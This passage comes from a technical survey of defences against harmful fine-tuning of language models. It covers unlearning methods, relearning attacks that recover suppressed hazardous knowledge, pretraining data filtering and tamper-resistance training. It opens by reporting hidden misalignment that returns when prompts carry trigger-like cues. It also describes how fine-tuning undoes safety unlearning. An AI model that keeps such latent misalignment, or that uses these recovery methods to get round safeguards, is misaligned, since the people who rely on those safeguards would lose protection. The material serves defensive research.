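Later safety training did not reliably remove the misalignment. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour could pass the standard test but still fail when the prompt contained a cue from the code. Training on 10 examples quickly restored refusals, but this may not extend to this kind of misalignment. In models trained with an inoculation prompt, misaligned behaviour also returned when they were given instructions that resembled that prompt, including some with the opposite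 meaning.

These defences still reduced misalignment, including on prompts with a cue. But Kaczér and colleagues and Azarbal and colleagues both measured general misalignment with questions from the same standard set, so some of their low rates may be due to the lack of a cue in those questions. A provider who has fine-tuned a model on a customer's data should also test it with questions that match the format and subjects of that data.

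## Removing a capability by unlearning, and what relearning recovers

The defences against harmful fine-tuning leave the model capable of harm and try to keep that capability out of use. Similarly, the constraint in the one-dimensional example held x at 1, but the loss still fell towards x = 2, so training without the constraint could move x further. Unlearning aims to remove the capability itself, by further training or by editing the weights. If it succeeds, later training cannot re-expose the capability and would have to teach it again, with data that contain it.

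The difference is clearest for single facts. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model has lost this date, training on the dates of other events won't bring it back, because they carry no information about it. If the model has only learned to withhold the date, training on other dates may be enough. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turn this into a definition for questions whose answers nobody could guess. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after ordinary training and U the unlearning procedure. U removes the answer completely if

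$$I\big(U(\theta),Y\big)=0,$$

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the weights reveal about the answer. The unlearned weights would then be no different, apart from chance, if the organisation had started in 1949.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large network, but an attack can put a lower limit on it. The answer to a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit. If an attacker uses the unlearned weights to get 90% of such answers right, the weights must still hold at least 0.53 bits per answer. A failed attack proves much less, since a better attack may succeed.

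### Three losses for forgetting

Unlearning usually needs a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. Gradient difference combines the ordinary training losses on the two:

$$L_{\text{GD}}=-L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}.$$

With α = 0 this is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. It has no natural stopping point. If p is the probability of an answer to be forgotten, the first term is log p, which falls without limit as p approaches zero. The push on the model's raw score for that answer is 1 − p, so it grows from 0.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.999 at p = 0.001. Training therefore pushes hardest against answers the model has already stopped giving, which can damage the model's other capabilities.

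Negative preference optimisation (NPO) fixes this by adapting DPO. It treats the forget set as rejected answers and has no preferred ones:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right)\right].$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), π_θ(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities of a text x under the current and original models, and β is a constant. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r = π_θ(x)/π₀(x). This factor shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 1, it is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as it was originally, and 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. Developers usually add a loss on the retain set to this method too.

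Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of answers. At a chosen layer, it minimises

$$\sum_{t\in\text{forget}}\lVert h_t-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_{t\in\text{retain}}\lVert h_t-h_t^{0}\rVert^2,$$

where h_t is the activation vector at token t, h_t⁰ is its original value, u is a random direction and c sets its length. On text from the forget set, the later layers receive something close to noise.

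RMU works well by ordinary tests. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on the chat model Zephyr-7B with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or hacking. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.3% to 30.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 57.5%.

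### The held-out relearning test

Such scores can't distinguish a model that has lost the answers from one that withholds them. Deeb and Roger designed a test that can:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Split them at random into a larger set T and a smaller set V.
2. Unlearn both sets, and check that the model still does well on other tasks.
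3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

Since T contains no information about V, training on T can't teach the facts in V, so if the model's accuracy on V rises well above guessing, those facts must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts in T and 157 in V. They unlearned from plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the result would not depend on one format. They tried six learning rates and kept the best result, because a poorly tuned attack can miss remaining knowledge. To check that training on T teaches nothing about V, they took a model that had never learned a set of random birthdays, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy reached only 31%.

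They summarise the outcome as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after training on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after training on }T}.$$

Suppose the original model scores 70% on V after training on T. Unlearning lowers accuracy to 30%, and retraining raises it to 63%. The recovery rate is 63/70, or 90%. The formula doesn't correct for guessing. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%, which would count as a recovery of 36%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives 38/45, or 84%, so the correction makes little difference in this example.

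For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% whether the unlearning method was gradient difference, RMU or training on incorrect answers. Retraining still recovered much of the knowledge when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retained tasks fell to 25%.

The result was different for random birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. Recovery was still high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods, which is about what guessing would give. This finding comes from only one dataset, but it is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, which fine-tunes a model on facts about fictitious authors and then removes some of those facts. Unlearning may look more durable on such benchmarks than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

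A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal. If each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, training on T might leave V hidden. The test also needs independent facts, and nobody knows how to split a skill such as programming into parts that can't be inferred from one another.

### Masked knowledge

The simplest explanation is that unlearning masks knowledge without erasing it. Deeb and Roger built a model in which this was certainly true. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

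In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), Yang, Kim and colleagues looked for masks in models that had unlearned facts about celebrities in the usual way. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the probability P of a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of P:

$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

Neurons with positive values support the answer, and those with negative values suppress it. Erasure should mainly shrink the positive values. In most of the unlearned models, however, the negative values grew by more than the positive ones shrank. This suggests masking but does not prove it, because the measure is a first-order estimate.

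Their method, SSIUU, extends the gradient difference method with a penalty that keeps the suppressing influence from growing. They tested it on the three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The unlearned models answered none of the tested facts, and the table gives the share they answered after retraining.

| Method | Llama, after a tenth of the forgotten facts | Qwen, after a tenth of the forgotten facts | Llama, after 1,000 harmless instructions |
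|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48% | 28% | 33% |
| NPO | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| RMU | 53% | 42% | 14% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 5% | 13% |

SSIUU had the lowest rate in each column, but its lead over NPO on Llama was small. After retraining on 30% of the forgotten facts, Qwen recovered 29% of the rest even under SSIUU. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy fell to about 33%, the level of guessing, so the recovery rate seems to cover only facts that the model got wrong at that point. Some of the recoveries may therefore be luck, since the model would get a few of those facts right by chance after any further training.

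Masking explains why the knowledge is still there, but not why training on other facts recovers it. There are at least three possible explanations for this recovery.

### Damage to general knowledge

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, blame the recovery of unlearned facts on collateral damage. Unlearning can make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" either by removing that fact or by damaging the model's general concept of "capital". By their measure, an update against the French sentence disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it disrupts the French sentence itself. An attacker who then trains the model on other capitals repairs the general concept, which also restores the answer "Paris".

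Sondej and Yang's main evidence is a set of 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. In each run, they marked the point where loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. The attack reversed only the forgetting that happened after this point. If this is right, the 5% drop in accuracy that Deeb and Roger allowed on retained tasks was far too large, although accuracy and loss are different measures. But Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held in these runs, so it may not carry over to others.

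Their remedy, CIR, tries to forget without the damage. The update to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the activations a that enter the layer and the gradient g at its output. CIR looks for directions that are common to many texts, namely the average vector and the leading principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. It removes each such direction v from a, and does the same for g with its own common directions:

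$$a\leftarrow a-(a\cdot v)\,v,\qquad \Delta W=-\eta\,g\,a^\top.$$

This is the projection formula from the earlier sections, applied before the update is computed. Sondej and Yang chose this stage because damage tends to affect whole rows and columns of a weight matrix. In an example with capitals, the ratio of damage to useful forgetting was 33% when they filtered individual weights and 5% when they filtered whole rows and columns.

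They combine CIR with a loss called MLP breaking. For the feed-forward blocks, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge, it minimises

$$\frac{\max(0,\;m\cdot m_0)}{\lVert m_0\rVert^2},$$

where m is a block's current output and m₀ its original output. The loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles.

Sondej and Yang report that, after a relearning attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times the best rival's on WMDP's biology questions and 30 times on its cybersecurity questions. These multiples are large mainly because the rivals' reductions were close to zero, even though the rivals were allowed to raise the loss on ordinary text by 3% and CIR by only 0.1%. When the rivals were also limited to 0.1%, none lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point, even before the attack.

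*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more methods. It used Llama-3.1-8B and the held-out test, with 100 passes through T for the WMDP questions and 30 for the years of historical events. The table shows accuracy on V after unlearning and then after relearning. SAM and MCU are additions to CIR. Accuracy here is the average probability of the correct option, so guessing gives about 25%.

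| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| NPO | 23.9% → 57.1% | 25.9% → 66.7% | 27.9% → 63.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP breaking, CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP breaking, CIR, SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 36.9% |
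| MLP breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Relearning restored nearly everything that NPO had suppressed, as in the original test, but much less of what CIR had removed. This fits the damage explanation, since NPO raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 40–58%, while CIR with MLP breaking raised it by at most 1%. But the limit of 0.1% is not a general rule. When Xiao and colleagues combined CIR with RMU on the years of events, the loss on Wikipedia text rose by about 10%, yet relearning raised accuracy only from 30.7% to 37.4%.

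Even the recovery that remains under CIR may overstate what the models still know, because retraining may have taught them to guess better. Sondej and Yang looked at 28 cybersecurity questions from their own tests. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which the attack had raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven.

### Dominant components

Xiao and colleagues explain the reversal by the geometry of the activations. A few principal components account for most of the variation in a model's activations on the forget set. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the activations along these dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. Relearning reverses much less of the change along the minor components.

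They derive this pattern from a linear approximation of training. If σ_k² is the variance along component k, c is a constant and T_r is the number of relearning steps, the share of the change that relearning reverses is roughly

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}.$$

Suppose cσ_k² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 30 steps, relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the dominant component but only 3% along the minor one, which would take 3,000 steps to reach 95%. Under the formula alone, the minor components still recover fully, but more slowly. But Xiao and colleagues argue that they may never recover, because they carry details specific to individual texts, and those details cancel out when an attacker trains on other texts.

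Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the average direction and the leading principal components from the activations before computing the loss. With RMU, for example, the first term becomes ‖P(h_t) − c u‖², where P is the projection that removes these directions. The forgetting loss therefore acts mostly on the minor components.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from removing equal numbers of dominant, middling or random directions. After relearning, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 31.6% with dominant directions removed, 36.9% with middling ones removed and 37.6% with random ones removed. Removing the dominant directions also worked best for biology. Another check compared CIR with and without MCU at almost equal accuracy after unlearning and with almost no change in the loss on Wikipedia text. MCU still lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity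 and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology, so damage to general performance can't explain the difference.

Without CIR, however, MCU lowered accuracy after relearning by less than four points in five of six comparisons. If the dominant components were the whole explanation, avoiding them should have helped more. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of components to remove based on accuracy after relearning, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is. The number hardly mattered for cybersecurity, but accuracy after relearning on biology ranged from 24% to 37% depending on how many components were removed. On Qwen3-8B, adding MCU to CIR lowered cybersecurity accuracy after relearning from 41.7% to 36.4%, so the benefit isn't limited to Llama.

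Another attack, designed for MCU, trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. It raised accuracy on V only from 25.8% to 28.7% for cybersecurity and from 23.9% to 28.0% for biology. The attack is useful as a stress test, but an attacker who has the original model doesn't need to recover the capability.

### Sharp minima

Another possibility is that the unlearned model sits in a sharp minimum, a narrow hollow of the unlearning loss that a small change of the weights is enough to leave. If the loss around the minimum is ½ay², a step of 0.1 raises it by 0.005 when a is 1 and by 0.5 when a is 100. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flatter ground by minimising the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

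$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;L(\theta+\delta).$$

Fan and colleagues proposed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) as a defence against relearning in 2025. Xiao and colleagues found that adding SAM lowered accuracy after relearning in 14 of 18 comparisons, but by less than two points in six of those 14. When they added SAM to NPO, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions still returned to 57.7%, slightly above the original model's. Sharpness is therefore unlikely to be the main reason NPO fails.

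Xiao and colleagues conclude that SAM offers only limited and inconsistent gains compared with MCU, but in their 12 matched pairs, accuracy after relearning was lower with SAM in six and lower with MCU in the other six. Two of the six pairs that favour SAM rely on a row of results that is identical for cybersecurity and the years of events, which is probably a copying error. SAM can also reduce general ability more than MCU does. When they added SAM to RMU and CIR on the biology questions, MMLU accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 63.5% for MCU.

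The three accounts may partly describe the same thing. Directions that many texts share carry general knowledge, so a change along them does broad damage, and they also tend to be the dominant components. Xiao and colleagues add that the relearning loss probably curves most steeply in the directions that CIR removes, and gradient descent moves fastest where the loss is steep. SAM flattens the developer's loss rather than the attacker's relearning loss, which may be why SAM alone is unreliable.

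### Projections inside the model

Unlearning one subject can partly restore knowledge of another that was unlearned earlier. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), Wu, Wei and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn school biology in Llama-2-7B, and the model's accuracy on the subject fell from 64.0% to 36.3%. Its biology accuracy then rose to 41.1% after they unlearned chemistry and to 44.7% after they unlearned physics.

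Their alternative inserts a projection matrix after some of the model's layers:

$$P=I-Q^\top Q.$$

The rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, chosen to capture the forget set's activations and avoid directions the retain set uses. Training then adjusts Q to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. With Q = (0, 1), for instance, P turns both (3, 2) and (3, 5) into (3, 0), so later layers can't distinguish them. A second projection can't restore the difference. After the model unlearned four subjects in turn, its accuracy on them was 30%, about the level of guessing.

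To test relearning, Wu and colleagues made the model forget one biology topic, how genes produce traits, and then retrained it on two related topics, heredity and classification. Before retraining, most methods had brought accuracy on the forgotten topic below 40%; guessing would give 35%. After five passes through the retraining data, accuracy was 38.3% with the projection and 50.6% with the best alternative. This attack is milder than those that use 100 passes. The projection's inserted matrices also leave the model's other weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can delete those matrices and recover the original model.

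Forgetting a tendency is probably harder than forgetting facts. Sondej and Yang point out that CIR treats common directions as irrelevant, which makes sense for an obscure fact but not for something like deceptiveness, whose representations may occur in many texts. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, try to remove toxic language with pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt. They train a small classifier to distinguish the two using the model's activations, while training the model to make the classifier fail. A KL penalty keeps the model's behaviour on the harmless text unchanged. They report that the method resists relearning better than existing ones, whether the attacker trains on 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones, but they tested it only on small models (two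 versions of GPT-2 and the two-billion-parameter Gemma).

### Reapplying an update after fine-tuning

A provider that keeps control of the weights may not need unlearning that lasts through fine-tuning, because it can reapply the unlearning afterwards. McKinney and colleagues found that reapplying works best with their own method, K-FADE.

K-FADE looks for the change δ of the weights that makes the forget set less likely while altering the model's answers on the retain set as little as possible. If L_F is a score that rises as the forget set becomes less likely, the problem for a small step is

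$$\max_\delta\;\nabla L_F\cdot\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta\le\epsilon,\qquad\text{with solution}\quad\delta\propto G^{-1}\nabla L_F.$$

The matrix G measures how strongly each change of the weights affects the output probabilities on the retain set, so the constraint is an approximate limit on the KL divergence. Suppose there are two parameters, the gradient is (1, 1), and G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a step along the plain gradient can only reach (0.1, 0.1), for a gain of 0.2. K-FADE moves by about (0.01, 1), for a gain of 1. This is five times the gain for the same disturbance to the retain set, because K-FADE mostly changes the second parameter, to which the retain-set outputs are less sensitive. For a real model G is far too large to store, so McKinney and colleagues use a compact approximation.

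On Zephyr-7B, eight such steps lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, about the same as RMU. The average KL divergence from the original model on ordinary instructions was 0.029, compared with 0.053 for RMU. But 200 steps of fine-tuning on harmless biology papers restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Training on Wikipedia text fully restored it in models unlearned with RMU or another rival method, while the K-FADE model recovered somewhat less.

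The provider can store the difference between the unlearned and the base weights and add it to any fine-tuned version:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+\big(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Adding the difference takes one addition per weight and no further training. It lowered accuracy on the biology questions again, even when the fine-tuning data came from the forget set. The K-FADE difference worked much better than the differences from rival methods. The effect was only partial, so a provider would still have to test each model afterwards.

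A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could do this after every customer's run. It offers no protection once somebody else holds the weights, because that person can fine-tune the model and skip this step. McKinney and colleagues say that K-FADE is not an effective defence in that case. A developer who plans to release the weights has to keep the capability out during pretraining or train the model to resist relearning.

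## Keeping the capability out or making it hard to relearn

Language models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses large collections of text. If a developer filters out the texts about a subject before this stage, the model has no hidden knowledge of it for later fine-tuning to uncover. A developer who already has a trained model would have to retrain from scratch to do this, so other methods try to move the knowledge into parts of the model that can be removed, or to make it slow to relearn.

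### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack the biology that WMDP tests. Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword search looks for terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on WMDP's biology topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass, which was the case for about 92% of them.
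2. A small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those it judges to be about the unwanted topics.

For the first 500 billion tokens, they used the keyword search alone and removed every document that failed it. For the last 50 billion, they screened one model's data with both the keyword search and the classifier, and a more strictly filtered model's data with keywords alone.

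A model can answer 46% of WMDP's biology questions correctly by choosing the longest option, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also scored each answer without showing the alternatives, and in this format the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The attack consisted of up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the WMDP documents, or about 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to the original ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon disabled circuit breaking but taught the filtered models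 no more of the unwanted biology, as expected if the facts are absent from those models.

Filtering does not stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right documents can also read them without the model, so the model may add little in such cases.

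The kind of thing the developer wants to remove also seems to matter. In studies that filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which need no special knowledge. An attempt to go further by adding documents with false biology failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores. These models were weaker than others of their size and had no instruction training, so the results may not carry over to the most capable systems.

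### Steering knowledge into removable parameters

Filters miss some unwanted documents and flag some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the unwanted documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless. The paper's method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), trains on all the text but steers what the model learns about the target subject into a few designated parameters, which the developer later deletes.

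Before training, the developer sets aside a small removable part of every layer. In the larger of their two experiments, it was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units. How the model trains on a text then depends on its label:

- **Target subject:** run the whole model and compute the gradient as usual, but set it to zero for the permanent parameters. Only the removable ones change.
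- **Harmless:** run the model with the removable parameters set to zero, so that only the permanent ones take part and change.
- **Uncertain:** train normally.

After training, the developer permanently sets the removable parameters to zero. The rule for harmless text keeps the rest of the model from depending on those parameters. Suppose the model's output is r + f, where f is removable, and a harmless task calls for an output of 3. Ordinary training with both starting at zero would reach r = f = 1.5, and deleting f would halve the output. If f is held at zero whenever the model trains on this task, r has to reach 3 by itself.

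Unlabelled target texts could still change the permanent parameters, but once the removable part has begun to specialise, they mostly change that part instead. Shilov and colleagues measured the leakage by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so about 0.7% had leaked. If a data filter had missed the same text, all of it would have stayed in the training data. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny.

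In their other experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter dropped biology articles, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. To test relearning, they fine-tuned each model on equal parts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. The other columns of the table show the damage as lost compute, meaning how much less training an ordinary model would have needed to predict that kind of text equally well.

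| Method | Biology tokens to relearn | Lost on biology | Lost on related subjects | Lost on general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 85 million | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 92 million | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 13 million | – | – | – |

The values are negative because the filtered runs used the freed steps to train on other text. The training corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and relearning took roughly two thirds of that amount. Relearning after RMU took a seventh as much text as after SGTM.

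SGTM's advantage over filtering is less clear. At any given level of general ability, the SGTM model knew less biology than either filtered model. But the finished SGTM model was worse than the weakly filtered one at everything else, and when Shilov and colleagues matched the two for general ability before the attack, both models relearned biology in about the same number of steps. The case for SGTM is therefore strongest when the labels are poor. These models were too small for a test like WMDP, so all the results concern how well they predict text.

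### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, apply a similar idea to models that have already been through pretraining. Their method, REX, needs a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 such experts in each of 40 layers and uses eight per token. REX proceeds as follows:

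1. Find the eight experts in each layer that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for general text. Add a copy of each as a new target expert, and scale down the original.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text can change only the target experts, and general text has to do without them. Extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the target experts and general text elsewhere.
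3. Delete the target experts.
4. Apply RMU to the remaining experts to suppress what is left.

The second step doesn't always change the copies. For biology on Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues kept the copies fixed, so the separation came from weakening the originals and retraining them along with the router.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. Fine-tuning here means 250 million tokens of general instruction data.

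| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Target experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with target experts attached, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

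Deleting the target experts removes only part of the knowledge, and RMU suppresses most of the rest. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning then returned accuracy almost exactly to its level before RMU, so it reversed the suppression, as in the earlier relearning tests, but not the effect of the deletion. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its accuracy, so the choice of experts matters.

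Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% result, which applies when the developer does the fine-tuning with the target experts attached. Those experts absorb much of what the model relearns, and the developer deletes them before release. Somebody who downloads the public model has no target experts to attach, so 63.0% is the more relevant figure for fine-tuning after release. The 63.0% result came from fine-tuning on data without any life sciences, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker trained the model on biology.

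### Training against a simulated attack

Two models with the same level of a harmful capability can relearn it at very different speeds. Suppose the capability is the product wa of two parameters, where 1 is full capability, and an attacker minimises ½(1 − wa)² by gradient descent. Model A starts at w = 1 and model B at w = 0.1, both with a = 0, so both start with zero capability. At a = 0, the gradient changes only a, at a rate proportional to w. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, A's capability is 0.1 and B's is 0.001.

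Any loss that looks only at present behaviour treats A and B as equals. Tamper-resistant training, or TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2025, can tell them apart because it simulates later fine-tuning inside the training loop. Each update works roughly like this:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the capability the copy has gained.
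3. Change the original so that a future copy would gain less, and keep its performance on harmless text.

In symbols, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(A(\theta))\big],$$

where A(θ) is the model after a simulated attack A, and L_resist is high if the attacked copy has gained the capability. Averaging over attacks with different data and settings discourages a defence against only one of them. An exact gradient would have to follow the effect of θ through every simulated step, so a common shortcut measures the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it directly to the original.

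A short simulated attack can make a model seem much better protected than it is. After one step, B looks a hundred times safer than A, but it passes half of full capability after 31 steps, only about five times as many as the 6 that A takes. As a grows, it increases w, which makes a grow faster. An attacker who takes steps five times as large gets B past halfway in 7 steps.

### Sealing gradients

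Gradient sealing tries to create something like B's small w without simulating an attack at every update. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, use a property of the gates in many language models. A gate turns its input u into

$$\phi(u)=\frac{u}{1+e^{-u}},$$

and the gradient that reaches its weights is proportional to the slope φ′(u). This slope is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.027 at u = −5 and about −0.0004 at u = −10. If harmful text makes u strongly negative, training on that text hardly changes the gate's weights.

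The method first fine-tunes a disposable copy on sample data from the forbidden subject and records which gates' inputs rise, since an attacker would probably use the same gates. It then returns to the original model and trains it with a loss that suppresses forbidden answers, a loss that preserves normal ones, and a sealing term for the selected gates:

$$L_{\text{seal}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,u-\tau)^2\big],$$

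where τ is a negative threshold. The seal is only partial. In one measurement, the average slope at the selected gates fell by about 23% on the attacker's texts and 11% on harmless ones.

For WMDP, Li and colleagues gave the defender and the attacker different documents and attacked Zephyr-7B for 150 updates of 16 examples each. After 125 updates, accuracy on the biology questions was 34.1% with sealing, 34.8% with RMU and 65.4% with no defence. RMU did slightly better than sealing on the other two summary measures. Longer attacks have recovered much of what RMU suppresses, so this attack was probably too short to distinguish the defences.

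They also tested whether sealing could stop a model from learning new facts, using questions and answers about 20 invented authors. The attack lasted ten passes through 200 of these question-and-answer pairs. After five passes, an undefended nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 90.9% on extraction strength, a measure of how much of the answers a model can reproduce. With sealing it scored 92.9%. The score fell to 45.1% when the defender had prepared with exactly the questions the attacker would use, but a real developer can't count on knowing those questions. Sealing helped some smaller models. On Llama-3.2-1B, it cut the best score an attacker could reach while keeping at least 90% of general performance from 50% to 28%. Sealing's protection seems to depend heavily on how well the developer can guess the attacker's data.

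### Immunisation by plateau regions

Immunisation means making harmful fine-tuning slow. Earlier methods tried to do this by raising the condition number of the harmful loss, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest curvature. When this ratio is high, gradient descent has to take small steps to stay stable in the high-curvature direction, so it makes little progress in the low-curvature one.

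Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a high condition number is not enough to make relearning slow. For example, the loss ½(100x² + y²) has a condition number of 100. Starting at x = y = 1 with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent needs about 230 steps to reduce y to a tenth. But the first step takes x to zero, which lowers the loss from 50.5 to 0.49, so an attacker would be nearly finished after one step.

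Their method, BECON, therefore also tries to place the model on a plateau, where the harmful loss has little slope. During training it takes a trial step of length ρ down the harmful gradient and penalises the resulting improvement,

$$L_H(\theta)-L_H(\theta_{\text{trial}})\approx\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert,$$

so the penalty is small only where the harmful gradient is small. Two more terms aim to raise the condition number, using the gradients of small batches as rough measures of curvature. In one test, a customer's data contained 20% harmful examples, and the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts after ordinary safety training. The rate was 20.1% with the condition-number terms, 10.4% with the plateau term and 3.7% with both. The plateau seems to do more of the work.

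Attackers with the weights can train on harmful data alone, and for as long as they like. In that setting, Llama-2-7B gave the following share of harmful answers after BECON:

| Passes through the harmful data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

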